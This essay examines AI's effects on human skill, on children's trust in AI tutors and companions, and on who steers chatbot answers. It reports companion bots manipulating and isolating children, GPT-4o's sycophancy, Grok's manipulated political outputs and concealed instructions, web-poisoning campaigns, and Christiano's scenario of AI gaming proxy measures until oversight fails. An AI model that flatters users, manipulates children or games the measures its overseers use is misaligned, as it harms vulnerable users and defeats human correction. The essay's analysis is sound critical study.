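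Losing a skill is more serious when people also need it to check the machine. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that three-quarters divided by a half is three-eighths. A student with a feel for fractions will see that this can't be right, because more than one half fits into three-quarters, but one without it won't be able to tell. Students also need fractions for algebra, which is a reason to learn them even if a machine will always do the dividing.

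Better AI compensates for users' loss of skill only up to a point. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 4 per cent of its answers and a skilled user catches 60 per cent of those mistakes, leaving 1.6 per cent of answers wrong and unnoticed. If the next version makes half as many mistakes but its users catch only 20 per cent of them, the figure is still 1.6 per cent. The users are no safer, and they are more exposed if a later update makes the system worse.

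One objection is that schools could teach judgement directly. A restaurant critic doesn't have to be a chef, and Goldman's novice can check an expert's track record without having the same expertise. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and a pupil could learn to estimate an answer without learning to calculate it. On this view, pupils should spend less time doing work that machines can do and more time finding faults in what machines produce.

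Shen and Tamkin's results offer some support. The gap between the two groups was smallest on questions about reading code. Two participants had the AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, more than any other group of AI users. But two people are far too few to draw conclusions from, and both were experienced programmers who already knew what to ask.

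Other results from the same experiment count against the objection. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is what someone supervising an AI most needs to do. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. Four participants checked their code constantly but relied on AI to judge or repair it, and they averaged 24 per cent, the lowest score of all.

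Nobody in these experiments was taught judgement separately, so the objection remains largely untested. A fair test would have some pupils practise dividing fractions and others practise finding mistakes in finished solutions, then compare how many of a chatbot's errors each group caught a month later. The answer may differ between subjects. Estimating is probably enough to catch a misplaced decimal point, but someone who had never learned to find an adenoma probably couldn't recognise that one had been missed.

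Until there is better evidence, it is safer for people to keep practising any skill they would need to catch a serious error. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and separately record doctors' results with and without it. Some patients would have a less sensitive examination during those periods, although using simulated cases would avoid this. The kitchen fitter could do much the same by working out a price herself before she asks the chatbot for one. Unlike a doctor, she has no hospital to remind her, and she will probably skip it on a busy day.

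## AI as a guide to children

After finishing his fractions, a boy asks his AI tutor whether he should tell the teacher that his best friend copied his homework and got a better mark for it.

An AI tutor that teaches a child fractions may also end up giving the child guidance, which includes advice about how to behave, the manners and values a child picks up, and the sources the child comes to treat as authorities on what is true. A school test will probably expose a mistake in teaching fractions, but no test will expose bad advice about loyalty, and a child who takes enough of that advice will start to use it to judge later advice. Good results from AI tutors are therefore weak evidence that AI is a good guide.

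### How children decide whom to believe

Young children are selective about whom they believe. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child hears two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. When preschoolers later need to learn something new, they tend to accept it from the person who was right. From about the age of four, they can also favour informants who are more knowledgeable, older, more familiar or nicer.

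Confidence also sways children, though less than a record of accuracy does. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with the more confident of two speakers in 58.8 per cent of trials, but in only about 40 per cent when they had first heard that speaker make mistakes. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) found that three- and four-year-olds also usually sided with the majority when several adults disagreed with one about what an unfamiliar word referred to.

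These habits are simple versions of the tests Goldman recommends to adults, and they may mislead a child who applies them to a chatbot. A chatbot builds a good record by answering questions about planets and dinosaurs correctly, but that record isn't evidence that it gives good advice about when to forgive a friend. The chatbot is also familiar and nearly always sounds confident.

Children may be misled most when AI devices agree with each other. Dietz and colleagues (2023) showed children videos in which someone told different things to two people, or to two smart speakers connected to the internet. Adults understood that information given to one speaker would be available to the other, but some children thought each speaker knew only what it had been told. A child who makes this mistake could ask the speaker in the kitchen and then the one in the bedroom the same question, and take the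 matching answers for two independent opinions.

### Choosing between a teacher and a machine

In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (2026), Haber, Kumar and colleagues asked 310 American children aged four to six whom they would go to with questions such as how fish breathe underwater. Some chose between a voice assistant and another child, and the rest between a voice assistant and a teacher. In both experiments, most children preferred to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations.

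The assistant's explanations were circular half the time, for example that lights turn on because someone turns on the switch, but children still tended to rate it as good at explaining. When the teacher's explanations were circular, the ratings split about evenly. The quality of the assistant's explanations did have some effect, since more children favoured it over the teacher when its explanations were sound. Six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

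The comparison was somewhat unfair to the teacher, because each child chose the assistant they knew best from Alexa, Siri and Google, while the teacher was a stranger shown in a picture. The experiment shows that young children will readily take facts from a machine, but it doesn't show that they would believe Alexa over their own teacher.

Children may be more careful about personal matters. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) found that children aged four to eight were more likely to trust a voice assistant about facts and a person about personal information, and that older children made this distinction more sharply. They seemed to be reasoning about what each source could know. Today, that reasoning would make children less careful with a chatbot that remembers a year of their conversations, because it has a good deal of information about them.

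In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had children aged three to nine play a guessing game with either a human or a humanoid robot, and found no substantial difference in how much the children trusted their partner. In *The Minds That Matter*, children judged robots that researchers described as having some kind of mind to be better sources of knowledge, and better company, than a control robot. A toy company could produce the same effect by describing its robot this way on the packaging.

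A little evidence suggests that children carry habits from talking to machines into talking to people. Hiniker and colleagues (2021) gave children aged five to ten an AI character that sometimes talked very slowly, and taught them to speed it up by saying "bungo". The researchers then secretly asked the children's parents to speak slowly, and at least half the children said "bungo" to them. Just over half the parents reported hearing it at home afterwards. The children may only have been playing, since "bungo" is a funny word.

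Children's judgement of how much to trust chatbots seems to improve slowly with age. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle-school students who built their own chatbots trusted them more than the designs' quality warranted, while high-school students' trust matched quality more closely. The two groups had different lessons and schedules, so age may not explain the difference.

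### How many children ask

Estimates of how many children use AI for company or advice depend heavily on what a survey counts. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, asked teenagers aged 13 to 17 about "AI companions", which it defined as digital friends or characters they could text or talk with whenever they liked. About half used one at least a few times a month, and 72 per cent had used one at least once, a figure that includes those who tried one only briefly.

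Figures for particular uses are lower. At the event recorded in Brookings' *The AI Generation* (2025), the law professor Gaia Bernstein cited an earlier Common Sense study in which 18 per cent of teenagers used general chatbots for advice on a personal issue and 15 per cent for company. But the event's chair said that at least 45 per cent of students ask ChatGPT for advice on mental health, friendships and relationships. So a large minority of teenagers probably seek guidance from AI.

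The evidence on younger children is weaker. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) reports that nearly half of children aged 7 to 11 told the company Aura that talking to a digital companion feels like talking to "a character or a friend". This answer combines two different things, since children have always talked to characters without mistaking them for friends. Aura also sells safety software to parents, so it benefits when they worry. In the same article, nearly 30 per cent of parents of children aged eight or under said their child had used AI learning tools, but these are mostly for instruction rather than companionship.

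### Toys, companions and lawsuits

The AI toy bear that Schmidt described to the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021 is now a product. Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) describes companies racing to put AI into toys, nurseries and classrooms. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys. One of them, a talking bear called Kumma, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes with them. Its maker temporarily suspended sales.

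Tests of companion apps have had similar results. Bernstein showed an exchange from Common Sense's testing in which a companion told a tester posing as a child that being with anyone else would be a betrayal. A week after Bernstein tried a character on Character.AI herself, she got an email in the character's name saying that it missed her. Such tests show what a product can do when someone is looking for harmful behavior, but not how often children encounter that behavior when they aren't looking for it.

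An earlier product, Mattel's Aristotle, was a speaker with a camera for children's bedrooms. Mattel withdrew it after a public outcry, before it had been tested. Nautilus' *Should You Get an AI Nanny for Your Child* presents the withdrawal as a missed chance for researchers to learn how children grow up with such a device.

Several families have sued over the alleged harm chatbots did to their children. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her teenage son died by suicide, alleging that its chatbot contributed to his death. He had exchanged affectionate messages with one of its characters just before he died. Another suit quotes messages that encouraged a 13-year-old to think of his parents as abusive. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) reports that a mother in Texas alleges that sexually explicit messages manipulated her son and led to self-harm. It also reports that the parents of a 16-year-old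 who died by suicide told Congress they believed his death was avoidable.

The messages are evidence of what the systems produced, but the claim that they caused a death or an injury is an allegation. It is hard to prove because a child who confides in a chatbot for months may already have been in distress. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, but at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so there was no verdict on causation. By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

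These are the worst cases, and a company can try to prevent them without changing what a chatbot ordinarily says to a child. The argument about guidance has to hold even for a chatbot that never says anything a parent would find shocking.

### Why it may be worse for a child

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected that children might grow up with an assistant that was "babysitter, tutor, adviser, friend". It could teach them almost any language or subject. But they also thought people might come to prefer such assistants to other human beings, who are more "disagreeable" and worse at guessing what one wants. They called this "another great experiment", and predicted that the participants would eventually ask whether it had altered their experiences in ways they did not expect or accept.

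Those participants would have to answer with minds the experiment had helped to form. The kitchen fitter can compare a chatbot's advice with what she learned from 30 years of dealing with people, but her son has ten years of experience and is still working out what a good friend is. If the same system, or its successor, advises him at 25 about whether to marry or whom to vote for, he may judge its advice by standards he got from it. If he came to distrust it, he would have no earlier way of thinking to go back to, as an adult would.

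This is a stronger form of premise 4, because children might never acquire independent judgement, rather than acquire it and then lose it. It is almost entirely untested, since no generation has grown up with chatbots and most of the trust experiments lasted less than an hour. Gardner-McTaggart and Blyth, in *The moment we may be missing*, claim that predictive systems already steer children before they have time to reflect, but they offer no data and concede that this steering is never complete. The experiments on selective trust also suggest that four-year-olds already check their sources to some extent.

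Children's lack of consent can't by itself be the objection to AI guidance, because no child consents to an upbringing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to decide which influences wrong a child who is too young to consent. As *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains, he thought children have "rights-in-trust", adult freedoms that others must preserve until the child is old enough to use them. For example, cutting off a baby's legs would violate its right to walk later, even though it can't walk yet. Discussing a case in which Amish parents wanted to take their children out of school early, Feinberg argued that courts should try to send children into adult life with as many opportunities open as possible.

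On this view, a guide can give a boy opinions without wronging him, since he can change them later, but it wrongs him if it leaves him unable to do so, perhaps because he has never had to defend a view against someone who disagreed. A parent writing for the University of Technology Sydney has a similar fear, that her daughter might come to think knowledge arrives complete and without effort.

In *No right to an open future*, Millum denies that any such distinct right exists. He argues that any justified claim made in its name rests on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes. Feinberg's standard is hard to apply literally, because every upbringing closes some options. Ten years of violin practice, for example, leaves less time for football. But Millum's objection barely weakens the argument about AI. That argument requires only that being able to reconsider one's beliefs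 is in a child's interest, which hardly anyone denies.

### A patient guide for a neglected child

A nine-year-old girl might have a father who drinks, a mother who works nights, and a school that has had four teachers in a year. Her AI guide is patient and accurate. It tells her how to treat a burn, helps her write an apology to a classmate, and asks how her day went, which nobody else does.

Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon who studies early childhood, would object that a child still misses something with a guide that never loses its temper and so never has to apologise. In *A Smarter Way to Think About AI and Kids*, she says that children grow through "mismatches and repairs", as when a parent snaps at a child and then makes it up to her. But this argument assumes a parent who does the repairing. The girl goes through many mismatches that are hardly ever repaired, and the guide may be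 the only one showing her what an apology sounds like.

Isabelle Hau, who runs a learning centre at Stanford, told the Brookings audience about children raised in Romanian orphanages in the 1970s and 1980s. Staff fed and clothed them, but nobody formed close relationships with them, and their brains were about 10 per cent smaller on average. This shows how much damage neglect can do, but not whether a machine could prevent it, because none of the children had one. Hau also described a study of young adults who used Replika, a companion app. As she summarised it, they had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts and slightly fewer friends.

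Taking the guide away from the girl and giving her nothing in its place would be very hard to justify, so the case is a counterexample to the view that AI should never guide a child. The case also raises a political worry, which Suskind described to University of Chicago interviewers as a choice between a future in which AI closes gaps in opportunity and one in which it makes human connection a luxury good.

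Suppose a town has 200 such children and £100,000 a year to spend on them. Weekly visits from a trained mentor cost £2,000 a year per child, so the money pays for visits to 50 children. If an AI guide costs £50 a year per child, the town could give one to all 200 children and still pay for mentors to visit 45 of them. That is probably a good bargain. The danger is that the council sees 200 children apparently being looked after for £10,000 and cuts the other £90,000.

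AI could also help human specialists support more children. Drew Barvir's company, Sonar Mental Health, uses AI to assist human wellness specialists who work with children in places where such specialists are scarce, so each child still deals with an adult. Barvir has a financial interest in this design, but it means children don't have to choose between an AI and no help.

### Parents, churches and television

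Parents pass on a religion, an accent and a set of prejudices to their children before the children are old enough to object. Churches and schools deliberately influence children in similar ways, and television does so to sell products. Defenders of AI can ask why a chatbot should be different if these influences are acceptable.

Some influences on children are acceptable only within limits. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that parents' rights depend on the child's interests and are considerably fewer than most people think. If that is true of parents, who love their children and live with the results, a company that provides a chatbot can hardly claim more. Schools publish what they teach and parents can complain about it, but a child's conversation with a chatbot may have no witness.

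Television is the closest precedent, because a few channels once reached children across a whole country, but it couldn't respond to them. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) argues that the more an AI's conversation resembles that of a warm, responsive adult, the more a young child will bond with it as a trustworthy friend. The article is an opinion piece, but Di Dio's robot study gives some support to the idea that children can trust a responsive machine about as much as a person.

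The number of influences in a child's life may matter more than whether one of them is a machine. Suppose a boy has ten hours of conversation a week with his mother, his grandfather, two teachers and some friends. If he adds two hours with a chatbot, it accounts for a sixth of his conversation, and his grandfather will soon tell him if he is talking nonsense. If the chatbot instead replaces six of the ten hours, it accounts for most of his conversation, and nobody may have time to disagree with it. This could be harmful even if the chatbot gives better advice than his grandfather.

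By the same reasoning, AI can sometimes give a child a more open future. A girl in a strict sect who hears one view from her parents, school and neighbours could hear another from a chatbot. Feinberg would presumably have welcomed that, though the girl's parents would not. Children who already hear many views benefit less, and if thousands of them ask the same system about friendship and honesty, they may grow up more alike.

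Companion products are most worrying when they discourage other relationships. Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, told Axios that some chatbots present themselves as better than human relationships, for example by claiming to understand a child better than her brother does. Sycophancy has a similar but less obvious effect, because a chatbot that always takes a child's side makes everyone who argues with the child seem unkind.

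### Rules for companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue.

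A boy who chats with a companion for 50 minutes every evening spends nearly six hours a week with it and may never see the reminders. Even if he does, they may have little effect. Bernstein says that children who are told they are talking to a bot tend to forget it, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that knowing is enough to stop people from responding as if to a human mind. An operator that doesn't know a user's age has to give him only the general protections.

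China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required more of companies than California does. Companies would have to identify likely minors and move them to a special mode, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. A person would have to take over if a user spoke of suicide, and companies could not design a service to replace social contact. The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, so a homework tutor that answered a question about loyalty might fall outside it. Requiring a guardian's consent protects most children, but it could shut out a nine-year-old whose problems come from their guardians.

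In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they tell parents. The inquiry sets no standard for products, but the answers could support later rules or lawsuits and may supply some of the evidence that researchers lack.

All three focus on dangers that are fairly easy to name, such as sexual content, self-harm and compulsive use. A tutor that gave the fitter's son calm, decent advice about his friends every evening until he turned 18 would be legal in California. A law against that would require officials to decide which advice is good, and most parents would dislike that more than they dislike the tutor's influence.

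Design would be easier to regulate. Estes, in *An Infinite Mirror*, wants AI for younger children to nudge them offline and towards other people. He runs a company that sells AI for children, but others have tried a similar approach. Xu, He and Vigil (2023) built an e-book character that asked parents and children to connect the story to their own lives, which led to substantial conversations between them. When the fitter's son asks whether to report his friend, a tutor built on the same principle could ask what his mother thinks and wait for him to find out.

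## Who controls what the systems say

The company that makes the boy's AI tutor decides whether it sends him to his mother or gives him its own advice, and could change this overnight for every child who uses it. Premise 5 is that control passes to whoever steers the systems, or to no one. To show that a company or government is in control, we would need evidence that it can alter the answers and get roughly the result it wanted. Evidence that no one is in control would have to show the answers drifting in a direction that nobody chose and that people can't easily correct.

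### Where people can steer an answer

Suppose the kitchen fitter asks a chatbot whether the council should close her street. The developer chose the text that trained the model, and anyone who publishes on the web may have added to it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. He asked publicly, but the fitter can't tell from an answer which texts shaped it.

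Developers next use feedback to shape the model. In a common method described in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), the model writes four to nine answers to a question, people rank them, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer that ranks highly. Some developers also use AI models as raters. Users can notice the result if it is extreme. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people so heavily that many called it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different kinds of feedback. Users would probably not have noticed a milder change.

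Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Users are less likely to see the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. One version for Grok 4, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), included an instruction not to mention the prompt's contents unless a user explicitly asked. Companies can also add filters that block a question or alter an answer before it reaches the user.

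If the chatbot searches the web, anyone with a website can influence what it finds. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched online and picked up a viral joke about itself. If the chatbot shows its sources, the fitter can at least open them. Advertisers may have influence too. She can recognise a labelled advert, but she couldn't detect a payment that made one supplier's worktops come up more often in ordinary answers. OpenAI began testing labelled adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says they don't affect ChatGPT's answers.

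Developers disclose only part of this process, so even researchers usually can't tell which step produced a given answer. Users know even less because they see only their own conversations and can't tell when other people get different answers. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which otherwise identical users revealed different political views. Claude took a position on abortion in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

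Changes over time are just as hard to see. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups the same questions twice a day for 30 days and found three changes in the services behind them. On five days in mid-September, for example, Claude Opus 5 was clearly more neutral about US presidents' decisions. At its highest effort setting, the share of decisions it rated as having made no lasting difference rose to 14 per cent, from no more than 2.5 per cent on other days. Neither the interface nor the model's description of itself had changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. There is no sign that anyone was steering the answers politically, but ordinary users probably wouldn't have noticed if someone had been.

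### Grok in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics, partly because it replies publicly on X. In February 2025 users found that its instructions prevented it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and removed the instructions. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about the two men remained softer in April, although xAI said the instructions had not changed. The company may have retrained or otherwise adjusted the model.

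On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One person who posted a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok and bypassed the normal review, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

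Musk then began to complain about particular answers. When Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points out that Grok was right. Musk also disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

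Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. In a reply over the following days, Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Fortune, 2025). By 8 July Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", repeating stereotypes about Jews and recommending Hitler as the man to deal with them. That day, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction and stopped Grok's replies.

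xAI later gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said its experiments had identified the lines responsible. They told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. On this account, Grok was partly imitating the neo-Nazis who were goading it. If so, the many people who blamed the newest line had found only part of the cause, or the wrong one.

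The New York Times tested how xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC, using the instructions in place on different dates. On political violence, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May instructions, but attributed more incidents to the left under those from 6 July. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a business version of Grok without these instructions was much more neutral. The instructions therefore probably caused most of the slant.

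Musk could therefore change Grok's politics within days and at almost no cost, but he couldn't control the result very precisely. A third of the answers moved in the opposite direction from what he wanted, and the posts about Hitler embarrassed his company. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people mostly learn about clumsy attempts. If xAI had shifted a few answers slightly in private conversations, there might have been no scandal.

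Changes in later versions of Grok were harder to notice. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, scoring 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but gave liberals answers near or below the middle of the scale. Both versions often refused to take a position. Counting each refusal as a 5 gives overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so an ordinary test of political bias would have shown almost no change. The new pattern fits Musk's stated views, but Timoneda could not establish whether xAI intended it.

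### Governments

A government can influence what models say by regulating the companies that make them. China's rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and the answers they gave were shorter and less accurate. Chinese models are less cautious about some other political topics. When Timoneda's scripted users asked China's DeepSeek about independence for Catalonia, it usually took a position and tended to agree with them.

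Models from elsewhere also refuse questions. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. A Russian speaker who got no answer couldn't tell whether a government had demanded the refusal, Google had been cautious, or a filter worked badly in Russian.

The United States has used federal purchasing instead. An executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public, but a company that adjusts a model to win government contracts may well sell the same model to everyone. Somebody also has to decide what counts as neutral. Presenting both sides of the abortion debate reflects one view of how a chatbot should handle political questions, and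 many people on each side would reject that view.

Developers can also influence governments. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* warns that when a government buys a model, the developer's rules come with it. If a council uses a model to summarise residents' comments, an unelected developer's idea of which comments are offensive or irrelevant affects what the councillors read.

A foreign government with no power over AI companies can also try to influence their models by filling the web with material for the models to absorb. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. In a small study, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found far fewer cases and concluded that chatbots mainly cited such sites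 when few reliable sources covered a topic. If they are right, an attacker would have little success with a widely covered question, such as who won an election, but might do better with an obscure rumour about a village in Ukraine.

### When nobody is steering

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure, so they train it on measurable substitutes. A police force that wants less crime, for example, might measure reported crimes and how safe people say they feel. At first an AI system improves both figures by helping to prevent crime. As it becomes more capable, it may find it easier to improve them by discouraging complaints and hiding the force's failures.

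In Christiano's scenario, people notice the early problems and correct them with better measures and new rules, which works for a while. But the systems get better at satisfying each new measure, and people increasingly depend on the same systems to learn how things are going. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with systems this good at producing reassuring results. The figures still look fine, although the institutions behind them no longer do what anyone wanted.

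Timoneda cites research showing that if developers train a model too hard to satisfy human raters, its answers get worse by the standard the ratings were meant to capture. Models also learn to guess when tests reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's posts about Hitler are everyday examples of unintended results. OpenAI wanted answers that people found helpful, and xAI wanted replies that people found engaging.

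The later steps have much less support. OpenAI corrected its mistake within a week and xAI within a day, so both companies were able to correct their systems. But anyone could see those mistakes. Anthropic's researchers found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement, so a company relying on ratings might mistake such a problem for a success.

*AI Poses Risks* describes another problem that can arise without anyone being at fault. If AI makes a good letter effortless to write, the council can't tell which residents care most. Krier's reader raised the same problem about bargaining agents. It can happen even if every letter is honest and every system works as its maker intended. No company could fix it by correcting its model, but the council could ask residents some questions in person.

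### A provider with good intentions

Suppose instead that a conscientious company firmly controls the fitter's chatbot. The chatbot's answers are accurate and politically neutral, and the company's managers would be ashamed to slant them. This arrangement is still a problem according to republican political theory, a tradition of thought about freedom that is unrelated to the American party. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in defining domination as subjection to someone who has the power to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices. Power is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no control over it. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree, because the master could become cruel and the slave could do nothing about it.

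Whether a slanted answer counts as interference is open to dispute. Maas uses the word for coercion and social constraints, and a chatbot doesn't force the fitter to do anything. Pettit also counts manipulation, which would include deliberately hiding the accidents on nearby roads. Domination applies most clearly in the areas that concern Maas, such as health care, finance and the courts. A bank's software can affect whether the fitter gets a loan, and she has no say in how it works.

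Better explanations wouldn't give people more control over what AI systems say. Maas imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere in their lives. They understand him better but have no more power over him. Consulting the public doesn't give people power either if developers can ignore what they say, so Maas wants laws that would force developers to take citizens' contributions into account.

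A company that behaves well now may not do so later, because managers leave, owners sell, and Grok's instructions changed several times in a single month. This is one reply to the objection, from people who care only about results, that a well-behaved company harms nobody. A stronger objection is that the definition seems too broad, since newspaper owners also have power over what their readers learn. But readers can easily cancel a newspaper, so how far an AI company dominates its users depends a good deal on how easily they can leave.

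### Switching to another chatbot

The fitter can install a different chatbot in a couple of minutes, often for free. This competition gives companies a reason to behave well, and it is a good objection to the claim that any one of them controls what people think. But as with AI delegates, competition works only if she notices bad service, and she would have had little chance of noticing the changes Vasilyev found.

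The fitter also needs other systems she can switch to. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, although they count them differently. Neither has a monopoly, but she doesn't choose every system that affects her. The council picks the one that summarises residents' comments, and her son's school might pick his AI tutor. If they all run on the same company's model, changing the app on her phone makes little difference.

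A chatbot that has stored years of someone's conversations is harder to leave. Even changing models within the same company can be difficult. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that it lacked the rapport they had with GPT-4o and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with the older model. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, which shows that users have some power when enough of them complain. But the model they wanted back had a history of flattery, so competition may not reward the most honest chatbot.

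Switching systems also helps less if the alternatives are alike. Vasilyev had five set-ups from three companies score the long-term effects of 40 presidential decisions from −5 to +5. When two set-ups scored the same decision on the same day, one rated it harmful and the other beneficial in only about 4 per cent of cases. All five ranked the last four administrations in the same order. They may agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, and Vasilyev had no independent standard for telling which.

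Timoneda's results look very different from Vasilyev's. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 per cent of its answers and tended to favour the user's side, while Google's Gemma refused to take one in all 900 of its answers. The two studies are compatible, because Vasilyev required a score for every decision and Timoneda let the systems decline. Someone who switches chatbots may find one that is more willing to give its opinion or more inclined to agree with them, but may be less likely to find one that has reached a different conclusion about the evidence.

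### Agents and models of one's own

The companies that run search engines and social networks already control much of what people see, so people may not have been freer before AI. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents acting for users could weaken that control. An agent could gather posts from several networks and arrange them by what its user cares about, instead of by what keeps her scrolling. It could also make leaving a service easier by handling the move for her. Agents could find other people with the same complaint and help them complain or leave together, which few people have time to organise themselves.

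The platforms have reasons to resist. Amazon and WhatsApp restrict automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity. A senior executive at X has threatened to ban people who experiment with such agents. Pattison and colleagues think the courts may be moving towards requiring agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. A platform could then shut out any agent that threatened its business.

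Even if agents gain access, an agent that chooses the fitter's news, shopping and messages would give its provider more influence over her than any one website has now. She would gain independence only if the agent acted in her interests, or if she could replace it without losing the information it held about her.

Open-weight models offer more independence. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy. The developer can't change that copy, add hidden instructions to it or withdraw it. Researchers can also return to it years later, whereas Timoneda can no longer query Grok 3. Skilled users can retrain a copy to remove behaviour they dislike.

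But a copy keeps whatever its developer trained into it. Timoneda ran Gemma, an open-weight model, without going through Google, and the model still refused every question about abortion. Most people also lack the equipment or patience to run a model themselves, so they would probably use one through a company that could add its own instructions. Open weights benefit propagandists too. They still weaken premise 5, because a government or company that slants one model can't stop people from using another, and even a few independent copies make slanted answers easier to detect.

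### Published rules and outside audits

Publishing a model's rules gives outsiders a standard to judge it by. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants more people to be able to understand and help shape AI. But a published rule only helps if the model follows it, and the update that made GPT-4o overly flattering went against OpenAI's rules.

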